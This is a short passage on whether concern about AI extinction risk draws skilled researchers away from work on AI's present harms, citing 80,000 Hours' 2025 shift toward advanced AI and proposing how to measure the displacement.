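Concern about one harm probably diverts skilled workers from other harms more easily than it diverts charitable grants. A computer scientist who studies how AI systems fail could work on biased hiring programs or on systems that escape human control, and only a few employers may be competing for her. When 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate its new work on advanced AI, its staff had less time for new research on other problems. This displacement was deliberate, and the organisation would deny that it was a distraction. The time also came from a wide range of causes, not specifically from work on AI's present harms. To find out whether concern about extinction draws people away from that work, researchers would have to ask people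 who changed fields what they would otherwise have done, and check whether anyone took the jobs they left.
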